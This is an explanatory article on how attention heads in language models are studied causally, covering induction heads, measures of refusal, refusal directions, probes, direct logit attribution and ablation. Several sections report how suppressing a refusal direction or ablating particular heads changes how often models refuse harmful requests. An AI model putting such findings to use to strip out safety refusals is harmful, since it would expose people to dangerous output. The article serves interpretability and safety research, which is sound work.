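# Causal explanation of attention heads' functional roles in language models

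## What an attention head does and what explaining one requires

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly all large language models. Each head moves information from one place in a text to another. Large models contain hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, study what individual heads do.

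Some of this work concerns safety. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have found heads whose removal makes a model refuse less often. This result shows that a head affects refusal, but not what the head detects, what it passes on to the rest of the network, or whether it would do the same if someone phrased the request differently. An engineer also needs to know those things to repair a faulty model or build a monitor on top of one head.

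### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Much of the work on heads uses the description of the next steps in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the vector for its token. The network then applies a stack of layers. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer that follows it processes each position separately. Every head and every MLP layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components.

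After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities and picks the next token from them.

Heads are the only components here that move information between positions. Without them, a model could predict the next word only from the current one. A head's output is one term in a sum, so we can ask how much it raises or lowers a particular logit. The answer is slightly approximate because real transformers also rescale the vector before each component uses it, and the equations below omit that step.

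### One head's computation

Call the residual stream vector at position *i* $x_i$. A head has four matrices of learned weights: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. To produce its output at position *i*, it compares that position with every position *j* up to and including *i*:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

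In the first line, the head forms a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each source position. Their dot product is the attention score, which most implementations also divide by the square root of the key's length. The second line applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the third line, the head forms a value vector from each source, averages the values using those weights, and projects the result back into the residual stream. Queries, keys and values often have only 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so one head can move only a small part of the information at a position.

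The four matrices work in two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form what Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, which affects only the attention weights and so sets where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes once it attends somewhere. We can see that the two are separable by running the model once, recording every attention weight, and running it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the second run, each head is a linear map from source vectors to outputs.

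The split also limits what a head can do. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a one-layer model in which a single head helps predict both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit handles all three words together. The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in small models and could predict them from the weights.

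### A refusal head in numbers

A made-up head that pushes a model towards refusing attends to three source tokens, "poison", "the" and "please". Suppose the QK circuit gives them scores of 2, 0 and 0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the softmax divides 7.39, 1 and 1 by their total of 9.39. Suppose also that, through the OV circuit, full attention to "poison" would add 3 to the logit of a word that opens a refusal, full attention to "the" would add nothing, and full attention to "please" would subtract 1.

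| Source token | Score | Attention weight | Effect if fully attended to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "poison" | 2 | 0.79 | +3 | +2.36 |
| "the" | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| "please" | 0 | 0.11 | −1 | −0.11 |

The head adds about 2.25 to the refusal logit, and deleting it would take that amount away, at least before any later layer reacted.

Suppose someone rewords the request and the head then contributes less to refusal. This could happen in two ways. The score for "poison" might fall to 0, so that each token gets a third of the attention and the head's contribution drops to 0.67. Or the attention might stay the same while the vector at "poison" no longer carries what the OV circuit was turning into refusal. If that token's effect falls from 3 to 0, the head contributes −0.11. Someone who recorded only the head's effect on the logit would see a weakened refusal head in both cases,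 but each would need a repair in a different place.

The word in the table is also a simplification. By the middle of a network, earlier layers have added a lot of information to the vector at "poison", so the head might be responding to the word itself or to a summary of the whole request stored at that position.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the standard example of an attention head whose role researchers understand well. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models with two attention layers and no MLP layers. These heads continue repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, the head raises the logit of B when A appears again. In a novel that has already mentioned "the Dursleys", it helps the model finish the name the next time "Durs" appears.

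This takes two heads. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding B also records that A came before it. When A appears again, the induction head's query best matches the key at B's position, because that key contains the record of A. The head attends there, and its OV circuit copies B into the prediction. The first head's output has become part of the second head's key, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition.

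In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned this into a testable definition. The test gives the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads that Elhage and colleagues had identified behaved as predicted on such sequences. The relevant QK and OV matrices also had mostly positive eigenvalues, roughly as expected of matrices that match a token with itself and copy it.

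Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in a simplified transformer and task, training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and they found that three of those dimensions account for the induction head's appearance. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on a sequence-prediction task when the outputs of all induction heads were set to zero, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of the model also contributed.

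Even this example was more complicated than it first looked. Elhage and colleagues later fixed a software bug that had affected one of their diagrams, and the corrected diagram showed that two of their induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Refusal and its three usual measures

Repetition is easy to score because there is one right next token. Refusal is harder to score because a model can decline in many phrasings, for many reasons, and at different points in an answer. Researchers mostly use three measures of refusal, and a head can look important on one and unimportant on another.

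The cheapest is the probability of refusal words. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, noticed that each chat model tends to open its refusals with a few stock phrases. They chose a small set $R$ of opening tokens for each model, added up the probabilities of those tokens, and took the log-odds:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

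This needs only one pass through the model and no generated text, and it registers small shifts, which suits the study of single heads. But it is crude, because for Google's Gemma models the set contained only the token "I", from "I cannot", and many helpful answers also start with "I". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) checked a similar measure, the log-probability of "I can't", on a Llama model for which about 88% of refusals began that way. On a balanced sample, the measure ranked a refusal above a non-refusal about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

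Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, cause more trouble for measuring refusal at the first token after the prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled several chains of thought for each prompt in four open models, then several answers for each chain. With the chain fixed, answers varied much less in whether they refused. Some of the decision therefore takes shape during the reasoning, and the first token comes too early to show it.

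Another measure looks inside the network, at the position of the residual stream along a "refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions, averaged it again over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

For a new prompt, a high projection of the residual stream onto the direction *r* suggests that the model will refuse. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, suppressing this direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

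The paper's title now looks too strong. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed a good deal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical). Yet pushing a model along almost any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and benign, and only the style of the refusal varied with the direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used closely matched prompts to compare refusals of unsafe requests with refusals where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Those two directions were more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they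 were closest.

For explaining heads, the bigger worry is what the direction represents. A contrast between harmful and harmless prompts picks up anything that differs between them. Arditi and colleagues say that "refusal direction" is only a functional name and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that extracted separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered. This is closer to isolating refusal, but the refused prompts will usually be more harmful too. So a head that writes along such a direction may be signalling that the prompt is dangerous, while other components produce the refusal.

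The remaining option is to let the model answer in full and have a judge, usually another language model, rate the result. Phrase matching is a poor substitute. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared methods with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses that a list of stock phrases flagged as refusals, 93.0% were refusals, but the list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones. A model fine-tuned as a judge agreed with the human labels on 90.0% of responses.

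Judges also have weaknesses. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), two judges agreed closely overall, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88, but agreement between the main judge and a native speaker fell to 0.56 in Telugu. What the judge rates also matters. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that a classifier built to detect harmful content usually undercounted fine-tuned models' refusals of benign requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was.

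A judge's rating comes closest to measuring what people care about, but it can miss a small effect. If refusal leads by 10 logits, removing the toy head's contribution of 2.25 probably won't change any answers.

### Presence, importance, role and explanation

People say that a head "detects harm" or "controls refusal" when they have shown different things. We can separate four claims, each stronger than the one before. *Presence* means that some information, such as whether a request is harmful, can be read from the head's output. *Importance* means that intervening on the head changes a measured behaviour. A *role* is a statement of what the head computes and passes on, precise enough to predict its effect. An *explanation in context* is the claim that this role accounts for the model's behaviour on a particular prompt.

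A component's output can contain information that the component does little to turn into behaviour. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained further as an assistant. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only the outputs of the attention layers or the MLP layers. Attention outputs were more informative on average in all 36 models. They then measured how far each layer's output shifted the balance between refusal words and compliance words, and compared the shifts on harmful and harmless prompts. By that measure, MLP layers contributed more than attention layers in every assistant model. Harmfulness was already detectable in the base models, and further training did not make it systematically easier to detect, but it did increase the MLP layers' contribution to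 refusal in all 18 pairs.

These results concern whole attention layers, so they do not rule out an individual head that writes refusal directly. Heads may also matter a lot through what later MLP layers do with their output. When Weng and colleagues altered earlier attention outputs, the final leaning towards refusal changed, but it changed much less if they reset the later MLP outputs to their original values. Looking only at a head's direct effect on refusal words can easily miss this indirect influence.

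A head's importance to a behaviour is weak evidence of its function. A head might affect refusal because it detects danger, because it tracks where the user's message ends, or because removing it damages the model's language in general. *ConsisGuard* (2026), a study of models that screen requests against a safety policy, used causal tracing, which measures heads by their effects, to choose which heads to work on. Its researchers state that they do not assume the chosen heads fully explain the screening behaviour.

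A description of a head's role has to rule out some behaviour. On the toy prompt, "responds to the word *poison*" and "responds to a request to harm someone" fit equally well. They differ on a question about treating a poison ivy rash, where a head with the first role would still promote refusal. To decide between them, a researcher has to find out what at that position produced the score of 2. One way is to split the score into contributions from features, which are learned directions that tend to represent one recognisable thing.

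Even a well-established role may not explain the behaviour being studied. Olsson and colleagues were clear about what induction heads do with repeated sequences. They also suggested that these heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. They rated the evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models. The heads had the same role in both, but the researchers could not show how much of a large model's behaviour that role accounted for.

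### Why observation is not enough

Recording a model's activations and attention patterns as it runs can show that a signal is present in a head, which is a claim about correlation. Whether the head matters depends on what would happen if its output were different. Recordings alone can't establish this, because two networks can produce identical recordings on a set of prompts even though only one of them uses the head's output. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) decoded the residual stream layer by layer during 17 refusals and found that "sorry" was never the top prediction before block 22 and always was by block 23. The paper points out that this shows only when particular words take the lead and does not identify a causal decision point, although it could easily be mistaken for one.

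Another difficulty is that a head and a behavior may appear together because something else caused both. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form early in training, in the same short window in which in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and the timing matched across many models. They acknowledged that a more general change, such as the network learning to combine its layers, might have caused both. To test this, they altered the architecture so that even a one-layer model could easily form induction heads, and in-context learning then appeared in one-layer models that had lacked it. They also removed the heads from small models, and in-context learning dropped sharply.

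Attention patterns are also a poor guide to a head's role. A previous-token head seems just to attend to the preceding token, and its part in induction becomes visible only when one traces how a later head uses its output. Some heads attend to a default token when there is no match. The attention weight on that token can be large while its value vector is close to zero, so the head moves almost no information.

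Reading a model's weights can partly replace experiments. In an attention-only model, multiplying the matrices together shows what each path from input to output contributes. But Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have no weight on some pattern because another head already handles it, so even a complete table of weights needs interpreting. The method also fails at MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because their non-linear step prevents this kind of multiplication. In a full-sized chat model, a claim that the toy head's role explains a particular refusal has to be tested on that prompt, by changing what the head attends to or writes and checking whether the refusal changes as expected from that role.

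## Finding candidate heads

Testing heads by changing their outputs requires rerunning the model on every test prompt, once for each head. A model with 8 billion parameters can have 1,024 heads, so researchers usually rank the heads with a score that takes less compute and experiment only on those at the top. The common scores measure where a head attends, what a classifier can read from its output, how much it promotes one answer over another, or how far it pushes along the refusal direction. All of them are computed from ordinary runs in which no head is changed, so they can be wrong about what a head causes. If a head is wrongly ranked near the bottom, it may never be tested.

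### Attention patterns

The simplest score is how much attention a head gives to a token or span of interest. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu et al., 2025) used this score to find candidate "refusal heads" in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. When a user turns reasoning off, the model's input contains an empty span where the reasoning would have gone. Some heads attended strongly to that span when the request was harmful. Removing these heads lowered a refusal signal more than removing random heads did, but the signal was measured from the model's internal state, not by counting refusals in its answers.

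An attention weight doesn't measure what the head writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates the problem with two heads that read from the words "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is the name "Yuki". One gives those words a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while the other gives them a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3.

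In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could produce the same prediction, so the model's actual weights were not the only possible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, without training a model that would produce them, and that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed the prediction little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes changed it a lot. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, treats these results as a reason for the field's move to interventions and calls raw attention weights insufficient evidence of causal importance.

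Recent experiments suggest that attention is a fair guide to roughly where a computation happens but a poor guide to which heads or positions matter. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a 421-million-parameter model that picks from a list of options, each with a name and a description. Across layers, the amount of attention to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with that attention's effect on the choice, but across heads the correlation was 0.01. No single head had a large effect in this model, so there was little for a head-level score to detect. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found a similar pattern in a network trained on number theory, where attention correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions mattered but not which of them mattered most. Position 11 was one of the two most attended positions but was not in the top ten by causal effect,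 while position 31 had the largest effect and received almost no attention in the head that the paper examined.

A head's attention pattern can also depend on the kind of text. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified several influential heads that attend like induction heads when a prompt contains worked examples, but not on repeated random tokens. Screening for induction heads with repeated random tokens would have missed them.

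### Probes on each head's output

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. To probe a head, a researcher records its output $z$ on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot z + b)}}$$

predicts the label. A probe that does well on new examples establishes presence, but not importance.

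Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared heads' probe accuracy with their causal effect. They collected 9,342 pairs of secure and vulnerable programs written by Llama-3.1-8B, covering five kinds of security flaw, and trained a probe on every head. They then took the 256 heads with the best probes, set each one's output to zero in turn, and measured how much the model's preference for the secure program changed. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and effect was at most 0.072 in absolute value for any flaw. The most influential head for each flaw ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

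Yan and Yao tested only the top quarter of heads, so their correlations probably understate how well probes separate promising heads from unpromising ones. Within that quarter, however, the probe ranking was no help. When Yan and Yao steered the model towards secure code by adding a vector to selected heads, the heads picked by probes worked less well than those picked by zeroing, and less well than steering a whole layer. *ChainSearch* (2026) reports a similar result on a synthetic reasoning task, where heads selected for how well they separated two classes of example were no consistently better for steering than random heads.

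Probing sometimes fails to produce a shortlist. For one of the flaws Yan and Yao studied, no head reached 65% accuracy, and for another, 960 of the 1,024 heads did. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) used small non-linear probes on the 960 heads of a 7-billion-parameter chat model to predict how far off the model's confidence in an answer was. No probe explained more than 10% of the variation. *COMPASS* (2026) therefore adds a causal step to its selection and keeps only heads that change the generated answer when altered.

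### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how far a head pushes the model towards one answer over another. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the unembedding matrix's vectors for two competing answers, such as the first words of a refusal and of a helpful reply. For a head with output $h_i$, the direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$(u_a - u_b)\cdot h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(u_a - u_b)\cdot W_O W_V x_j$$

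The right-hand side splits the contribution by source token, much as the last column of the toy head's table did for a single logit. Each token's share depends on both the attention weight and what the head writes.

The method can suggest a head's role as well as rank heads. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied it to a network that fills digits into a grid. One head lowered a digit's logit throughout any column that already contained the digit, and raised it in columns where the digit was missing. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used the method to find the head that contributed most to a model's mistakes on the letter A, and found that it promoted Q.

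The main weakness of direct logit attribution is its assumption that a head's output reaches the end of the network unchanged and that nothing in between responds to it. A head that detects danger can score zero if a later MLP layer uses its output to produce the refusal. The method can also overstate a head's effect. In a four-layer model, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found that six of the eight heads in a later layer together erased about 91% of what one head in the first layer had written. Direct logit attribution credits the first-layer head with an effect that mostly never reaches the output, and credits the erasing heads with an opposite effect when they are only removing what that head wrote.

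Gema and colleagues tested a version of the score at scale. They hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that the model could answer only by understanding the fact, not by copying from it. They scored each head by how much it contributed to the right answer from the hidden fact, minus how much it contributed from an equal length of other text. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier attention-based method cut it only to 0.292.

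Removing heads that push towards an answer is bound to make that answer less likely, so Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that pushed just as hard towards the answer, but from other parts of the text. Performance stayed close to normal, so the first heads' connection to the hidden fact mattered, not just the size of their push. The advantage over attention was less consistent. When they scored heads by attention alone, but kept the comparison with other text, the attention score did about as well in two of six models and better in one once they disabled 20 or more heads.

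### Projection onto the refusal direction

For refusal, researchers often replace $u_a - u_b$ with the refusal direction $r$ and score a head by $r \cdot h_i$. This avoids choosing particular refusal words and can find middle-layer heads whose signal later layers turn into words.

It is unclear whether *r* represents refusal or danger, so it is also unclear which of the two a head's score measures. The score also depends on the layer used to compute *r*. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) computes a direction at every layer and keeps the one that works best in validation. A head far from that layer may write the same information along a somewhat different direction and get a low score.

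### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used these tools to study why some reasoning models answer harmful requests. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream, at the last token before the model begins its answer. The positive examples were harmful requests that the model had refused, and the negative examples were harmless requests with helpful answers. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then ran it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

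In models with poor safety records, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller, and the models then refused more often.

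Because the closing template is the same every time, Yin and colleagues suspected that heads were bringing in something from earlier in the text. They took each head's output at the cliff, set the other heads in its layer to zero, and passed the result through the probe:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

This is a projection like the one above, with the probe's weights as the direction. Most heads had little effect on the score, but a few pushed strongly against refusal. The paper calls these "refusal suppression heads".

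Yin and colleagues then set the outputs of the most negative 1%, 3% and 10% of heads to zero. At 10%, the refusal score more than doubled. At 3%, or about 30 heads in a model with 1,024, the share of harmful answers fell below 10%. Before any change, two of the models they studied gave harmful answers to 19% to 38% of test requests. They also used the size of the drop to choose 700 examples for safety training, which lowered those rates to 3% to 6%. This result is useful, but it isn't evidence about the heads, because the training could change any part of the network.

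The ablation is decent evidence that the heads matter. The rise in the refusal score adds little, since the same probe had selected the heads for lowering it. The fall in harmful answers is better evidence because a separate classifier judged the text. But both tests used harmful requests, where a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense also looks safe. Yin and colleagues did not generate answers at the 10% cut-off because removing that many heads can make the output collapse. Tests on harmless requests would show whether ablation at the 3% cut-off also degraded the output, though less severely.

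The evidence that the heads' role is to suppress refusal is much weaker. The probe's training examples mixed harmfulness with refusal, as does the contrast behind the refusal direction, so the plateau might mean only that the model recognises a harmful request. Yan and colleagues trained separate probes for harmfulness and refusal in Qwen3-4B. For refusal, they compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Harmfulness was easy to read throughout, but the refusal signals for the two groups overlapped during the reasoning. If the models with a cliff work similarly, they may never have settled on refusing.

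The probe's scores may also mean different things at different positions, because Yin and colleagues trained it at the end of the closing template and then applied it to ordinary reasoning text. Safer models show no cliff, which suggests that this mismatch does not fully explain the drop, but it is still unclear what the plateau measures.

Even if the heads do lower refusal, this may be a side effect of another role. They could signal that the reasoning is over and an answer is due, which would favour answering regardless of the request. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* makes this more plausible by showing that, in one Llama model, heads that select an answer to multiple-choice questions also suppress refusal. Yin and colleagues suggest that the suppression heads respond to particular earlier content, but they do not identify it. An account of the heads' role would need to identify that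 content and predict which prompts produce a cliff.

### Detecting harm and promoting refusal

A head could support refusal by detecting that a request is harmful or by making the model more likely to decline. Chu, Sun and Weng, in the 2025 workshop paper *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, call the first kind "detection heads" and the second "refusal heads". Strengthening both kinds raised the share of safe responses from Llama 3, as judged by a classifier, from 77% to 99% under one automated attack and from 15% to 99% under another.

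Their fuller study, *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), sets out how they find each kind. They wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a key word makes the request harmful, such as "bomb" and "model". The detection score is the average change in attention from the last token of the prompt to the word that differs:

$$D = \text{average over pairs of}\;\left(A^{\text{harmful}}_{\text{last},\,t} - A^{\text{neutral}}_{\text{last},\,t}\right)$$

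The refusal score comes from the model's replies. Chu and colleagues compute a refusal direction $d$ by the usual subtraction of averages, but from the residual stream during the replies to harmful and neutral prompts. They then project the head's average output $\bar{h}$ during the harmful-prompt replies onto it:

$$C = \text{average over replies of}\;\left(\bar{h}\cdot d\right)$$

Detection heads and refusal heads need separate scores. $D$ tests the QK circuit on the prompt, and $C$ tests what the head writes during the reply. A detection head might pass on the information that the prompt is about a bomb in a form that looks nothing like refusal, so $C$ would miss it. A refusal head might read a summary from the end of the prompt without ever attending to the word "bomb", so $D$ would miss it.

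Chu and colleagues then tested whether the detection heads feed the refusal heads. They ran a model on both prompts in a pair and replaced only the detection heads' outputs in the harmful run with those from the neutral run. In five of six models, this closed between 19.5% and 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. The reverse swap closed between 39.4% and 70.6%. So in those models the refusal heads depend on the detection heads' outputs. The swap doesn't show that the detection heads detect harm specifically, because it also transfers any other information they carry about the word.

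In Llama 3, the two swaps closed only 0.7% and 18.2% of the gap. But strengthening the detection heads alone raised that model's safety rate from 72% to 97% under one attack. The intervention worked well in the model where the proposed pathway had the least support, so a successful edit doesn't prove a head's role.

Chu and colleagues also tested whether the heads respond to harm or just to alarming words and difficult questions. In a Qwen3 model, the detection heads contributed 0.276 to the refusal direction on harmful prompts, 0.082 on harmless prompts designed to look harmful, and 0.019 on maths problems. Llama 2 and a third model showed the same ordering. This counts against the heads being simple word detectors, which would react to "poison ivy". But Chu and colleagues had selected these heads by their attention, and this test measured what they write. The results therefore leave open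 two different roles. On the harmless prompts, the heads might not have attended to the alarming words, or they might have attended to them as usual and written something different.

### Different scores, different heads

Rankings often disagree even when they are meant to find heads for the same behaviour. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) compared three scores on a classifier: how far a head pushes towards the correct class (direction), how large its contribution is, and a combination of the two. The researchers removed the top six heads by each score. When they ranked heads on correctly classified positive examples, removing the combined score's picks lost the most positives, 257 compared with 161 and 117 for the other two scores. When they ranked heads on correctly classified negatives, removing the heads picked by direction alone reduced overall performance most.

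Some of the disagreement arises because the scores measure different things. *ASGuard* (2025) found that Sahara, a method that ranks heads by the effect of removing them, identified heads involved in refusal generally, while circuit analysis was better at finding heads tied to one particular weakness. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads and "function vector" heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, are distinct groups, though their scores are correlated. Searches for different functions can also find the same heads. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), the heads that contributed most to refusal overlapped notably with those that contributed most to hallucination, so the label "refusal heads" describes how they were found more accurately than what they do.

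A group of heads can matter a great deal even when each head looks replaceable. Gema and colleagues compared their top ten heads with the top ten from activation patching, which measures causal effects one head at a time. The two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that the heads on their list matter together but are not necessarily essential individually.

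## Removing heads by ablation

Ablation tests what the model would do without the top-ranked heads, which the ranking alone doesn't show. Researchers replace a head's output or attention pattern with something uninformative and run the model again. If the model then refuses fewer harmful requests, the head is important to refusal on those prompts. But there are several possible replacements, and a head that looks essential with one can look irrelevant with another.

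### What goes in the head's place

Let $h_i(x)$ be what a head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ on prompt $x$. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with $\bar{h}$, the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, $x'$, picked at random. Uniform attention keeps the OV circuit but gives each of the first $i$ positions the same weight, so the head still writes to the residual stream but its attention pattern no longer depends on the prompt. Scaling multiplies the output by a factor $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and is equivalent to zero ablation at $\epsilon = 0$.

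| Method | New output | Counterfactual question | Refusal logit lost by the toy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What if the head wrote nothing? | 2.25 |
| Mean | $\bar{h}$ | What if it wrote its average output on every prompt? | 0.75 |
| Resample | $h_i(x')$ | What if it responded to a different prompt? | Varies with $x'$ |
| Uniform attention | $W_O \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} W_V x_j$ | What if it read every position equally? | About 1.6 |
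| Scaling | $\epsilon\, h_i(x)$ | What if its contribution were weaker? | About 1.1 at $\epsilon = 0.5$ |

The last column continues the example of the made-up refusal head. Zeroing the head removes its whole contribution of 2.25. Making its attention uniform leaves a contribution of 0.67, the same as when the score for "poison" fell to 0. The effect of mean ablation depends on the head's output on other prompts. If its average output contributes 1.5, mean ablation removes only 0.75, the amount by which its contribution on this prompt exceeds its average.

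The result of mean ablation therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference prompts. If a researcher averages only over harmful requests, the average could be close to 2.25. Mean ablation would then remove almost none of the head's effect, even though the head pushes the model towards refusal on all of them. An average over harmless requests might be near zero, and mean ablation would then give about the same result as zero ablation.

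An average can also be a value that the head never produces. Suppose the toy head adds 3 to the logit on half of the reference prompts and 0 on the other half, for an average of 1.5. Resampling uses only real outputs, so it lowers the logit by 2.25 on some draws and raises it by 0.75 on others. Over many draws, the direct effect on the logit averages to the same 0.75 loss as mean ablation, but later layers are non-linear and may respond differently to the two methods.

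Ablating one head can also change where later heads attend. To separate out this effect, Olsson and colleagues used a second kind of zero ablation, in which they froze all attention patterns at their values from a normal run. Removing the head could then change what later heads copied but not where they attended. If a head matters under ordinary zero ablation but not under this version, it probably works by directing later heads' attention.

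### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm performance. It can delete information the model was using, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The replacement value may make later layers treat the prompt as a different prompt, or put them in a state that never came up in training. Only the harm from deleting information measures what the head was contributing.

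Replacing a head's output with zero may not be neutral, because the head might never output zero in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and they call mean ablation "slightly more principled" for that reason.

Li and Janson's solution is to search for the constant output that does the least damage:

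$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{loss}\big(M(x;\, h \to a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the normal model's prediction and $M(x; h \to a)$ is its prediction when the head always outputs $a$. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better on average than $a^*$, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and none of them beats $a^*$. All of these replacements delete the same information about the prompt, so any damage beyond that of $a^*$ comes from spoofing.

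They tested this on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the typical effect of zero ablation came from the replacement rather than the lost information.

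Optimal ablation can hide a head's role in refusal if every test prompt is harmful. The best constant for the toy head would then be close to a permanent danger signal, so the model would keep refusing and the head would look unimportant. Mixing harmful and harmless prompts avoids this, because no single constant is right for both.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

Zero ablation removes a head's output $h$, while mean ablation removes only $h - \bar{h}$, the output's variation around its average $\bar{h}$ (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). The two methods therefore differ by $\bar{h}$ and should agree when it is close to zero.

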